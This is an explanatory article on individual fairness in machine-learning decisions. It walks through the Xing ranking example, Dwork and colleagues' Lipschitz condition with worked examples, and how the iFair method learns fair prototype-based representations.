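# Individual Fairness and the iFair Method: Similar Outcomes for Similar Candidates

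## Fair treatment of individuals and fair treatment of groups

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. Computer scientists apply it to software that sorts people: models that shortlist job applicants, approve loans or estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most research on such software has pursued group fairness instead, which compares outcomes or error rates between groups such as women and men. iFair is a method for securing individual fairness by rewriting people's records before any model sees them. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, motivated it with a case from Xing, a German job portal similar to LinkedIn. In January 2017 a search there for "Brand Strategist" gave this ranking, of which the table shows the top ten and three lower places:

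| Rank | Gender | Work experience (months) | Education (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | male | 146 | 57 |
| 2 | female | 327 | 0 |
| 3 | male | 502 | 74 |
| 4 | female | 444 | 56 |
| 5 | male | 139 | 25 |
| 6 | female | 110 | 65 |
| 7 | male | 12 | 73 |
| 8 | male | 99 | 41 |
| 9 | female | 42 | 51 |
| 10 | female | 220 | 102 |
| 20 | female | 3 | 107 |
| 30 | female | 123 | 56 |
| 40 | male | 3 | 3 |

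Five of the top ten candidates are women, and they are spread throughout the list. The ranking passes the gender-balance test in *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), which also published the Xing data. With a target share of one half, the test requires at least one woman in the top four, two in the top seven and three in the top nine. Xing's list has two, three and four, respectively.

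The woman at rank 30 has 16 months less work experience than the man at rank 5 and 31 months more education. The man at rank 1 resembles her even more closely, with 23 more months of work experience and one more month of education. Few recruiters read as far as rank 30, so she is much less likely to be seen than either man, even though she differs little from them in these two columns.

Xing keeps its ranking formula secret, and Zehlike and colleagues found that a score built from experience, education and profile views does not reproduce Xing's order. The woman at rank 30 may lack something that the table leaves out, such as a particular skill, so the example does not prove that Xing wronged her. But it shows that a list can pass a gender-balance test with a gap like this in it, because the test counts women and men without comparing individual candidates.

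### Protected attributes and group measures

Gender is a protected attribute here, meaning that it should not influence the decision. Work experience and education are task-relevant attributes, by which an employer may properly judge candidates. Lahoti and colleagues leave it to domain experts, law and policy to decide which attributes are protected, and their method takes that decision as given. A protected group consists of the people who share one value of a protected attribute, and the group that needs protection can change from one search to the next. In other Xing results from the same month, men held nine of the top ten places for "economist", while women held eight of ten for "market research analyst".

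The division between permitted and protected attributes is not clean, because some permitted attributes are proxies, meaning that they correlate with a protected attribute and so reveal it. Employers have good reason to consider work experience, but it can also be a proxy. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) gives the example of gaps in an employment history, which may encode gender because of parental leave.

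Statistical parity is the oldest and most common measure of group fairness. It requires equal rates of favourable outcomes across groups. Write A for the group (0 or 1) and Ŷ for the decision, with 1 as the favourable one. Then statistical parity means

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Under statistical parity, an employer that interviews 30 of 300 male applicants must interview 10 of 100 female applicants, but it may choose any 10. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that invite enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take little care to invite the strongest ones. The invited candidates do badly, and the firm then has a record that seems to justify rejecting the group in future. Parity can also forbid correct decisions. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender who predicted every repayment perfectly and lent to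 exactly the people who would repay would violate parity.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a measure that avoids this second problem. Let Y be the true outcome, with Y = 1 for a person who repays. Equality of opportunity requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Equal opportunity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group's applicants who would repay, so that true positive rates are equal. Equalized odds is stricter. It also requires equal false positive rates, which means approving the same share of each group's applicants who would default. A lender that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would meet both criteria. But both criteria use averages over whole groups, so a lender can meet them while treating two nearly identical applicants quite differently.

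### Classifiers, rankings and their utility

A classifier labels each person separately, for example as "invite" or "reject", whereas a ranking places people relative to one another, so one candidate can rise only if another falls. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, treat this dependence as the crucial difference between the two tasks. Some rankings sort people by a formula that someone has written down. In a learned ranking, a model trains on candidates whose scores are known, predicts scores for new candidates and sorts them by the prediction. Sorting can magnify small differences, because two people with almost the same predicted score end up far apart in the ranking if many others score in between.

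Making a classifier or ranking fairer usually lowers its utility, which is how well it serves its purpose, measured against the labels or scores in the data. Experiments on iFair and related methods use five measures of utility, the first two for classifiers and the rest for rankings.

- Accuracy is the share of people to whom the classifier gives the label recorded in the data.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
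- Kendall's tau compares two orderings pair by pair and runs from 1, when they agree on every pair, to −1, when they disagree on every pair.
- Average precision takes the share of relevant candidates from the top of the list down to each relevant candidate, and averages these shares, so it is high when relevant candidates come early.
- NDCG, or normalized discounted cumulative gain, adds up the candidates' true scores with a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1) at rank i, then divides by the total for the ideal order, so that 1 is the best possible value.

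NDCG gives lower ranks less weight to reflect that readers pay them less attention. Rank 5 gets 39 percent of the weight of first place and rank 30 gets 20 percent, which gives a rough idea of what the woman in the Xing example loses. In some models of attention, the drop is steeper.

All five measures treat the recorded labels or scores as the truth, but these may reflect past unfairness. In an example from the FA\*IR paper by Zehlike and colleagues, airlines give black pilots fewer chances to fly. These pilots therefore accumulate fewer flight hours, and a ranking by flight hours passes the disadvantage on even though it scores very well on every measure of utility.

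### Changing the output, the training or the data

An engineer can leave the model unchanged and adjust its output. Hardt and colleagues do this for classifiers by choosing a separate score cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates match.

FA\*IR does the same kind of job for rankings. It re-ranks candidates who already have scores so that every prefix of the list (the top one, the top two, the top three and so on) contains a minimum number of protected candidates. The user chooses the protected group and a minimum share p, and the required numbers come from a comparison with coin tosses. Suppose women are the protected group and p is one half. A fair coin lands tails three times in a row 12.5 percent of the time and four times in a row about 6 percent of the time. With a threshold of 10 percent, the top three may therefore contain no women, but the top four must contain at least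 one.

To build the list, the algorithm keeps one queue of protected candidates and one of everybody else, both sorted by score. At each position, it checks whether the next prefix would fall short of its minimum. If so, it adds the best remaining protected candidate; otherwise, it adds the best remaining candidate from either queue. A long list involves many tests, so even a ranking made by fair coin tosses would fail at least one of them more than 10 percent of the time. FA\*IR corrects for this by using a lower threshold for each test, about 3 percent for a list of forty with p at one half. The guarantee also depends on having enough protected candidates.

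FA\*IR addresses individual fairness only by measuring how much a candidate loses by ranking below someone less qualified. Its designers judge a ranking by the largest such loss, but they treat the incoming scores as correct. If FA\*IR received Xing's order as its scores, with women as the protected group and p set to one half, it would return the same top ten in the same order. The woman at rank 30 would gain nothing, because women already fill their share.

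Another option is to change the training by adding a fairness constraint, or a penalty for unfairness, to the objective that the model minimises. This can work well, but the remedy then applies to only one model and one task.

The simplest change to the data is to delete the protected column, but Hardt and colleagues dismiss this "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective because other columns usually allow a good guess at the missing one. In résumés, even word choice can indicate gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real, anonymous job-seeker profiles. They paired every profile with 40 names, so the men's and women's résumés were based on identical qualifications, then removed the names and neutralised the gendered word forms. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies still told male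 from female with 82.5 percent accuracy on ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7 percent on Gemini's, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which was associated with the women's names.

Those résumés were machine-written, and a model that can infer gender may not act on it. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether gender cues affect outcomes. They gave 18 language models nameless résumés that were identical in everything relevant to the job but differed in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, such as building custom PCs or baking pastries. When the models scored candidates one at a time, résumés with male-associated details ranked above those with female-associated ones in all four ethnic groups. When the models compared candidates head-to-head, which gender they favored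 depended on the ethnic group. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so little can be inferred about real applicants from the size of the effect. Still, outcomes differed even though the résumés had no name or gender field to remove.

A more thorough change to the data is to rewrite the whole record. A later classifier or ranker (the downstream model) then receives the rewritten version, called a representation, in place of the original. Two candidates with nearly the same experience and education should have nearly the same representation, whatever their gender. Any number of downstream models can train on these representations, including models that nobody had planned when the representations were made. However, rewriting can remove information that an employer legitimately needs, which lowers utility.

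### From Dwork to iFair

Dwork and colleagues gave the first formal definition of individual fairness in a paper they posted in 2011 and published in 2012. Their rule, the Lipschitz condition, is that two people's outcome probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between the two people, a number that measures how different they are for the task. The researchers assumed that somebody, perhaps a regulator, would supply that number.

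Richard Zemel, one of the paper's authors, was also the lead author of *Learning Fair Representations* in 2013. The method in that paper, LFR, learns a representation meant to combine accurate classification, statistical parity and faithfulness to the original records. It handles only yes-or-no decisions and one protected group, which the user must name in advance.

iFair followed as a preprint in 2018 and a conference paper in 2019. Lahoti and colleagues kept the idea of a learned representation, which they compose from a small number of prototype records, but they dropped statistical parity from the objective. They also removed the need for a label to predict, so the same representation can feed a ranking as well as a classifier. To their knowledge, iFair was the first method to provide individual fairness for learned rankings.

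## The formal definition: outcomes may differ no more than people do

In the definition by Dwork and colleagues, a decision rule gives each person a probability for every possible outcome, and the decision-maker then draws the outcome at random with those probabilities. Write V for the set of people, A for the set of outcomes and Mx for the probabilities that the rule M gives to person x. The rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of people x and y in V,

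D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, and D measures how far apart their probabilities are. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz when its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, still treat this condition as the canonical formulation of individual fairness, and they write the multiple as a constant in front of d, which is 1 in the original definition.

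The distance from a person to themselves must be zero, and the distance between two people must never be negative and must be the same in both directions. Most treatments also assume the triangle inequality, though Dwork and colleagues do not strictly need it. Under this inequality, the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

For a yes-or-no decision, *Fair and Optimal Cohort Selection for Linear Utilities* (Bairaktari, Nguyen and Ullman, 2021) gives the condition as |p_x − p_y| ≤ d(x, y), where p_x is the probability that x gets a yes. The chances of two applicants at distance 0.1 can differ by at most ten percentage points. The inequality does not determine which of them should have the better chance. If d measures differences in creditworthiness, a lender that aims a product at people with good credit and another that aims a different product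 at people with bad credit can both satisfy the condition.

### Two ways to compare chances

With more than two outcomes, D needs a definition of its own. Dwork and colleagues consider two. For probabilities P and Q, the total variation distance is

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes a. It equals the largest gap between the two people's chances over any set of outcomes. Lecture notes from Harvard by de Raaij (2026), *Fairness in Machine Learning*, picture two users whose chances of three outcomes are 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69 for one and 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69 for the other. Their total variation distance is half of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0, which is 0.01.

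The relative distance looks at ratios:

D_∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of |ln(P(a) / Q(a))|.

For the same two users, the ratio furthest from 1 is 0.11 to 0.10, so the relative distance is about 0.095.

Total variation never exceeds 1, so it suits a distance d between people that is scaled to run from near 0 for similar people to near 1 for very different ones. It also lets anyone read the limit as a number of percentage points. The relative distance has no upper limit, so it suits a d that is far below 1 for similar people and far above 1 for different ones. When d is far above 1, the condition hardly restricts how much outcomes can differ.

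The relative distance is also the stricter of the two, since D_tv is never larger than D_∞. The difference matters most for rare outcomes. If one applicant has a 1 percent chance of a job and another has a 0.1 percent chance, their total variation distance is only 0.009, although the first is ten times as likely to get the job. Their relative distance is ln 10, about 2.3. If one person has no chance of an outcome that another might get, the relative distance between them is infinite, so no finite d permits this difference.

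### The decision-maker's problem as a linear program

Many rules satisfy the condition, and the decision-maker will want the one that serves its purposes best. Let L(x, a) be the loss that the decision-maker suffers when person x gets outcome a, and write μ_x(a) for the probability of that outcome under the rule. The problem is then to

minimise Σ_x Σ_a μ_x(a) L(x, a)

subject to D(μ_x, μ_y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y, with each μ_x a proper set of probabilities, none negative and all adding up to 1.

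Fairness is a hard constraint here. The decision-maker can put any preference into the loss function L, however bigoted, but two people's outcomes still cannot differ by more than the distance between them.

For both choices of D, this can be written as a linear program, in which the objective and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software solves such programs efficiently. For a yes-or-no decision, the total variation constraint |p_x − p_y| ≤ d(x, y) becomes two linear constraints, p_x − p_y ≤ d(x, y) and p_y − p_x ≤ d(x, y). With more outcomes, total variation needs one helper variable per outcome and pair of people. The relative distance gives constraints of the form μ_x(a) ≤ e^{d(x, y)} μ_y(a), which are already linear.

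A problem that can be solved efficiently can still be large. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, each with its own constraints. The solution also covers only the people in V, so a new applicant has no probabilities yet. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending a rule from a sample to everybody is an additional challenge. Putting every conceivable applicant into V is rarely an option because, according to de Raaij's notes, m yes-or-no attributes can describe 2^m different people, which for 30 attributes is more than a billion.

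### A worked example with three applicants

Suppose A, B and C apply for a job. The distance between A and B is 0.1, between B and C 0.6, and between A and C 0.7. The employer wants to interview only A. Failing to invite A costs it 3, and each invitation to B or C costs it 1, so its expected loss is

3(1 − p_A) + p_B + p_C.

Without a fairness constraint, the employer invites A, rejects the others and loses nothing. But this hard cut-off makes A's and B's chances of an invitation differ by 1, while their distance allows a difference of only 0.1. The difference between A's and C's chances is also too large.

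With the condition imposed and p_A kept at 1, B's chance must be at least 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. C's chance must be at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 because of A, and at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 because of B. At these minimums, the loss is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. The employer can't reduce it by lowering A's chance so that the other two can fall too, because each percentage point off p_A adds 0.03 to the loss and removes at most 0.01 for B and 0.01 for C.

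| Rule | p_A | p_B | p_C | Employer's loss | Lipschitz condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invite only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| Invite A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | broken |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | satisfied |
| Invite everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | satisfied |
| Optimum of the linear program | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | satisfied |

Under the fairness constraint, this employer holds 2.2 interviews on average instead of the one it wanted, a loss of 1.2. Whether that loss is justified depends on whether 0.1 is the right distance between A and B, which can't be determined mathematically.

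The result also depends on the employer's losses. If the loss from missing A were 1.5 instead of 3, lowering p_A would reduce the overall loss, and the optimum would be 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. The condition limits how much people's chances can differ, but the decision-maker still sets the general level of those chances.

With the relative distance and the same three numbers, the employer does much worse. It can no longer invite A for certain, because A's chance of rejection would then be zero and everybody else's would have to be zero too. The best it can do is invite A with a probability of about 0.68, B with 0.65 and C with 0.35, at a loss of 1.96, which is barely better than inviting everyone. Anyone who prefers the relative distance has to supply larger distances for people who are different.

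Zhao and Ng object that constraints on all pairs can be too restrictive, since a few difficult comparisons may force large changes to the whole rule. One relaxation keeps the constraint only for pairs within some radius. In the example, a radius of 0.5 would leave only A and B comparable, so C's chance would drop to zero and the loss to 0.9. Zhao and Ng relax the constraint further by comparing each person's prediction with a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. This shows which individuals' predictions differ from their neighbours', but it is a weaker requirement because deviations can cancel. Someone with a chance of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours, one at 0 and one at 1, looks perfectly consistent.

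### The need for randomised decisions

A rule without randomness gives everyone a chance of 0 or 1, so any two people's chances differ by 0 or 1. If all distances are below 1, as in the example, a difference of 1 is never allowed, so the rule must treat everyone alike. Duke University's slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) give this proof and conclude that deterministic classifiers that are fair in this sense are useless. In the example, the best fair rule without randomness invites all three applicants and gives the employer a loss of 2, which is 0.8 more than the lottery does.

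The condition is even harder to satisfy for rankings. If the outcomes are places in a list, a fixed order always gives two people different places, so the total variation distance between their outcomes is 1. Taken literally, the condition forbids any fixed ranking that includes two people less than 1 apart, even if it lists two identical candidates next to each other.

Some institutions select people partly by lot, but usually in a way that violates the Lipschitz condition. Several science funders accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots with equal chances among those in between. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) point out that this only moves the sharp cutoff, since a proposal just below the lottery tier has no chance while one just inside it may have a chance of one half. They tested two more elaborate lottery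 designs on review data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, and found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. They propose instead that chances rise in a straight line with the score, from 0 at a lower threshold to 1 at an upper one.

The linear program's solution has the same shape when the number of places is fixed. Bairaktari and colleagues start from scores that already satisfy the condition and want to select exactly k people. They show that the best fair solution shifts every score by the same constant, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. A separate rounding step draws exactly k people with those probabilities. If the scores are the optimum above and the employer has one interview slot, subtracting 0.45 from each score leaves A with a 0.55 chance, B with 0.45 and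 C with 0, so the employer interviews B almost half the time even though it wants A.

Many employers will find that absurd, but the philosopher John Broome has an argument for it, which *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* applies to algorithms.

According to that 2024 paper, Broome argues that two people who need a kidney equally have equal claims to it, and that fairness requires giving them equal chances. If so, he argues, it is implausible that someone with an only slightly weaker claim should have no chance at all.

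Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They treat grades and test scores as noisy evidence of merit. If there is a 60 percent chance that A is the better candidate, a fair ranking puts A first 60 percent of the time and B first the other 40 percent. Always putting A first overstates how certain anyone is that A is better. On this view, a lottery is justified because the employer is uncertain, and the closeness of the two records matters only as a sign of that uncertainty.

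There are practical objections too. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, note that a randomised classifier may treat the same person differently on two occasions, which conflicts with another intuition about fairness. It also gives people a reason to keep trying, because a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time on each case will probably err within a few hundred tries.

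### Similar chances, opposite results

The condition applies to candidates' chances, not their results. In the worked example, A and B are nearly identical, yet in one run out of ten A gets an interview and B does not. When that happens, B sees the rejection but cannot see the chances behind it.

How often this happens depends on how the employer draws the lots. If the employer tosses a separate coin for each of two identical applicants with a 0.5 chance, they get opposite results half the time. Wu and colleagues study an alternative that draws one random threshold between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone whose chance is at least that high. The probability that two applicants get opposite results then equals the difference between their chances, so identical applicants always get the same result. In the example, the employer would invite all three applicants 30 percent of the time, A and B 60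 percent of the time, and A alone 10 percent of the time. The drawback is that the number of invitations depends on a single draw.

A shared threshold cannot help when two equal applicants compete for one job. Singh and colleagues note that a coin toss is fair beforehand, but afterwards only one applicant has the job. If the same two people competed many times, the results would even out, but most hiring decisions happen once. Nobody can tell from a single decision whether the employer really tossed a coin. Singh and colleagues still prefer the toss to the usual alternative, such as choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90. They argue that this is also essentially random tie-breaking, but with a rule the employer can defend.

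### The constant rule

A rule that gives everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side is then zero for every pair. The linear program therefore has a solution whatever the distances are, but a bad rule can also satisfy the condition. *What's fair about individual fairness* gives the example of an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant to a college. The system treats similar applicants similarly, but those who would have succeeded at the college can still rightly complain.

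Only the loss function penalizes such rules, and the penalty may be small. If the loss from missing A in the worked example were 0.5, less than the loss from an unwanted interview, the employer would do best to give A a 10 percent chance and reject the other two outright. A rule's low violation count is therefore not very informative without its utility.

### Further processing and the link to privacy

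If a rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition, any later decision based only on its outcome satisfies it too, even if that decision is random. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertising network that sorted web users into 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences", which a credit card company used to choose the card to show each user. Suppose the network assigns segments at random under the Lipschitz condition, and the company shows its best card to a share f(a) of the people in segment a. The gap between two users' chances of seeing that card is largest when f is 1 in every segment that the first user is more likely to land in and 0 in all the others. That largest gap equals the total variation distance between their segment probabilities, which the condition already limits, so even a hostile company cannot push the gap past that limit.

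The guarantee no longer holds if the later step looks at the person again, as when an employer reads the CVs of a fairly drawn shortlist. It also does not cover a representation that gives two similar people slightly different fixed numbers, because a later cut-off can fall between those numbers.

This property has a counterpart in differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Differential privacy requires that changing one record alters the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number that the curator chooses. If databases take the place of people, d is ε times the number of records in which two databases differ, and D is the relative distance, then the Lipschitz condition is exactly differential privacy. In 2013 privacy researchers generalised the definition to arbitrary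 distances, which can be used, for example, to make nearby locations on a map hard to tell apart. The linear program for this version in *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the same ratio constraints as the one for fairness. The generalisation matters for selection because the ordinary definition counts even the slightest change to a record as one step. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a selection rule can be differentially private and still change abruptly when one review score moves by an arbitrarily small amount.

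## How iFair builds a low-rank representation

The linear program of Dwork and colleagues requires someone to supply the distances, and its solution doesn't cover applicants who arrive later. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) described both limitations as obstacles in *Learning Fair Representations* and tried to overcome them with machine learning. iFair reuses most of their method, LFR.

### The forerunner, LFR

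Zemel and colleagues imagine an impartial party that rewrites people's records and a vendor, such as a lender, that sees only the rewritten records but can build any classifier it likes. To rewrite the records, LFR learns K prototypes. A prototype is an invented record with the same columns as a person's record, so in hiring data it has values for experience, education and so on.

Ordinary clustering would put each person wholly into the nearest prototype's cluster, and two similar people on either side of a boundary would land in different clusters. LFR instead divides each person among all the prototypes, with larger shares for nearer ones. The share of person i on prototype k is

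u_ik = exp(−d(x_i, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x_i, v_j)),

where x_i is the person's record, v_k is the prototype and the sum runs over all K prototypes. This function, the softmax, turns any list of distances into positive shares that add up to 1. The distance d adds up the squared differences between person and prototype, each multiplied by a learned weight for its column.

Three losses guide the learning:

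- The parity loss is L_z = Σ_k |ū_k⁺ − ū_k⁻|, where ū_k⁺ is the protected group's average share on prototype k and ū_k⁻ is everybody else's. It is zero when both groups spread themselves over the prototypes in the same way.
- The reconstruction loss is L_x = Σ_i ‖x_i − x̂_i‖², where x̂_i = Σ_k u_ik v_k is the blend of prototypes that stands in for person i. It measures how much of the original record the blend loses.
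- The prediction loss is L_y = −Σ_i [y_i ln ŷ_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − ŷ_i)], where y_i is the recorded label (0 or 1) and ŷ_i = Σ_k u_ik w_k is the prediction. Each prototype has its own learned prediction w_k between 0 and 1.

LFR minimises A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y, where the user chooses the three multipliers. The parity loss applies to the shares rather than the decisions, but within LFR, groups with the same average shares also have the same average prediction. If women and men both put 30 percent of their shares on a prototype with w = 0.9 and 70 percent on one with w = 0.2, both groups have an average prediction of 0.41.

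None of the three losses compares two individuals, so Zemel and colleagues rely on the mapping for individual fairness, because it gives people with nearby records similar shares. They deliberately weaken this by learning separate column weights for the protected group and for everyone else, because the same attribute can mean different things in different communities. For example, high grades in economics may predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports may predict it in another. As a result, two people with identical records can get different shares if they belong to different groups, and LFR must know a new applicant's group.

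Lahoti and colleagues object that LFR's three competing goals make learning harder and that its representation is tied to one classifier. The second objection is a little too strong, because the representation transferred to a second task even though labels from the first had shaped it. Zemel and colleagues trained LFR to predict income, with gender as the protected attribute, and then used the same shares to predict age, a column they had withheld. Accuracy was less than 7 percent lower than with the original records, while the difference between women's and men's average predictions was more than 97 percent smaller.

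iFair drops the parity loss and the prediction loss, keeps the reconstruction loss, and adds a loss that compares people in pairs.

### The input table and the meaning of "low-rank"

iFair starts from a table X with a row for each of n people and a column for each of m attributes. An attribute with categories becomes one yes-or-no column per category, and rescaling then gives all columns the same variance. The user marks the protected columns, if there are any, but need not say which value, such as "female", needs protection. Write x_i for a person's full record and x_i* for the record without the protected columns.

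The rewritten record is a weighted average of the K prototypes:

x̃_i = Σ_k u_ik v_k.

For the whole table, X̃ = UV, where U holds each person's shares (n rows, K columns) and V holds the prototypes (K rows, m columns).

The rank of a table is the smallest number of vectors whose weighted sums can produce every row. The Xing data have 2,240 rows and 59 columns, so their rank can be as high as 59. With ten prototypes, every rewritten record is a weighted sum of the same ten vectors, so the rank is at most ten. The rewritten table still has 59 columns, including the protected ones, but the records can vary in far fewer ways. Because the shares are positive and add up to 1, each rewritten record also lies between the prototypes, for example on the line segment joining two of them or inside the triangle formed by three.

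The 2019 paper requires only that K, the number of prototypes, be smaller than the number of people. This does not guarantee a lower rank, because a table with 59 columns has a rank of at most 59 however many people it lists. Lahoti's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning*, restates the method and requires K to be smaller than the number of columns, which does guarantee a lower rank. The experiments met both conditions, using 10, 20 or 30 prototypes on tables with at least 33 columns.

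### Weighted distances and shares

iFair measures the distance between two records with one weight α_t for each column t:

d(x, y) = [Σ_t α_t |x_t − y_t|^p]^(1/p).

With p = 2 and all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary straight-line distance. A larger weight gives a column more influence, and a weight of zero removes the column from the comparison. iFair uses the same weights for everyone, unlike LFR. To get a person's shares, it then puts their distances to the prototypes into the same softmax formula as LFR.

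An invented example shows how much the weight for gender matters. Two candidates have the attributes (experience, education, gender), in rescaled units, with values (1.5, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1, 1), so they differ only in gender. The two prototypes are (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 1), p is 2, and experience and education each have a weight of 1.

Suppose first that gender has a weight of 0. Both candidates are then √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.803 from the first prototype and √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.118 from the second. The softmax gives a share on the second prototype of

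exp(−1.118) / (exp(−1.803) + exp(−1.118)) ≈ 0.327 / 0.492 ≈ 0.665.

The first prototype is all zeros, so each candidate's representation is 0.665 × (2, 2, 1). If gender has a weight of 1 instead, the candidate with gender 0 is farther from the second prototype and the candidate with gender 1 is farther from the first.

| Weight on gender | Candidate | Distance to (0, 0, 0) | Distance to (2, 2, 1) | Share on (2, 2, 1) | Representation |
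|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 1, 0) | 1.803 | 1.118 | 0.665 | (1.330, 1.330, 0.665) |
| 0 | (1.5, 1, 1) | 1.803 | 1.118 | 0.665 | (1.330, 1.330, 0.665) |
| 1 | (1.5, 1, 0) | 1.803 | 1.500 | 0.575 | (1.150, 1.150, 0.575) |
| 1 | (1.5, 1, 1) | 2.062 | 1.118 | 0.720 | (1.440, 1.440, 0.720) |

With a gender weight of 0, the two candidates get the same representation. With a gender weight of 1, the candidate with gender 1 appears to have 25 percent more experience and education than the other, although their qualifications are identical. The second prototype combines high qualifications with gender 1, so a candidate who resembles it in gender also gets higher values for experience and education.

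The example also shows that the rewriting loses information. Both candidates had more experience than education, but their representations have equal amounts of each, because every blend of these two prototypes does. Even a candidate who matched the second prototype exactly would give it a weight of only 0.953, so their represented experience would be 1.905 instead of 2.

The representation keeps a gender column even when gender has zero weight. Both candidates have 0.665 in that column, in effect a guess at their gender based on their experience and education. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate iFair with four college applicants, two men with a test score of 4 and two women with a score of 3. They suggest that iFair might break the link between gender and score by swapping the gender values of one man and one woman. The formulas would not produce that swap, because with zero weight on gender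 and race, the two men would get identical representations, including the gender column, and so would the two women. The rewritten gender value could still correlate with the test score, but it could not reveal more about an applicant's gender than the permitted columns already do.

### Reconstruction loss against fairness loss

iFair has no labels from which to learn what an employer needs. Lahoti and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the later task, the best way to keep utility high is to lose as little of the data as possible. Their utility loss is therefore LFR's reconstruction loss, the squared error over all people and all columns:

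L_util = Σ_i Σ_t (x_it − x̃_it)².

The fairness loss compares people in pairs:

L_fair = Σ_i Σ_j (d(x̃_i, x̃_j) − d(x_i*, x_j*))².

The second distance in this formula is the target. It covers only the permitted columns, so two people with the same qualifications have a target of zero whatever their gender, and any distance between their representations adds to the loss. The combined objective is

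L = λ L_util + μ L_fair,

where the user chooses λ and μ. In the experiments, both came from the values 0, 0.05, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100.

The two losses conflict over the protected columns. Lahoti and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from the formulas. The fairness loss leaves gender out of the target, while the reconstruction loss covers every column and is therefore lower when the original gender can be recovered from the representation. The losses for the two candidates above are as follows.

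| | Gender weight 0 | Gender weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss from experience and education | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Reconstruction loss from gender | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Total reconstruction loss | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Fairness loss | 0 | 0.38 |

Using gender worsens the reconstruction of the qualifications but improves the reconstruction of gender by more. If μ is less than about a fifth of λ, the combined objective is lower with a gender weight of 1 than with a weight of 0. An engineer could avoid the conflict by leaving the protected columns out of the reconstruction loss.

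Some attributes also affect the reconstruction loss far more than others. Lahoti and colleagues list five kinds of information for each Xing candidate: job category, work experience, education, profile views and gender. These take up 59 columns, so more than fifty of them must encode the job category. Each column has the same variance and counts equally in the loss. Reproducing job categories can therefore reduce the loss much more than reproducing work experience, even though an employer would probably care more about work experience.

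The balance between the two losses also depends on the number of people. Doubling that number roughly doubles the reconstruction loss, which has one term per person and column, but roughly quadruples the fairness loss, which has one term per pair of people. The same λ and μ therefore put more emphasis on fairness in a large dataset than in a small one, so a user cannot reuse one dataset's settings for the other.

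### Which distance serves as the target

Lahoti has published three versions of the target distance, and they are not equivalent. The 2019 paper uses the same weighted distance d for the target and for the representations. The thesis applies the weighted distance to the original records and a standard one, such as straight-line distance, to the representations. The third version is in the code of *FairDiverse* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit of 28 fairness and diversity algorithms for search and recommendation, including LFR and iFair. Lahoti's *Source code for fairdiverse.search.preprocessing_model.iFair* computes the targets once, before fitting starts, as unweighted straight-line distances over the permitted columns.

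The difference matters because the weights are themselves learned. In the two written versions, fitting can change the target as well as the representation. If it set every weight to zero, all target distances would be zero, everyone would get the plain average of the prototypes, and the fairness loss would vanish. This is the constant rule again, and only the reconstruction loss stands in its way. The code closes this loophole by fixing the targets in advance. (The loophole, too, is an inference from the formulas.)

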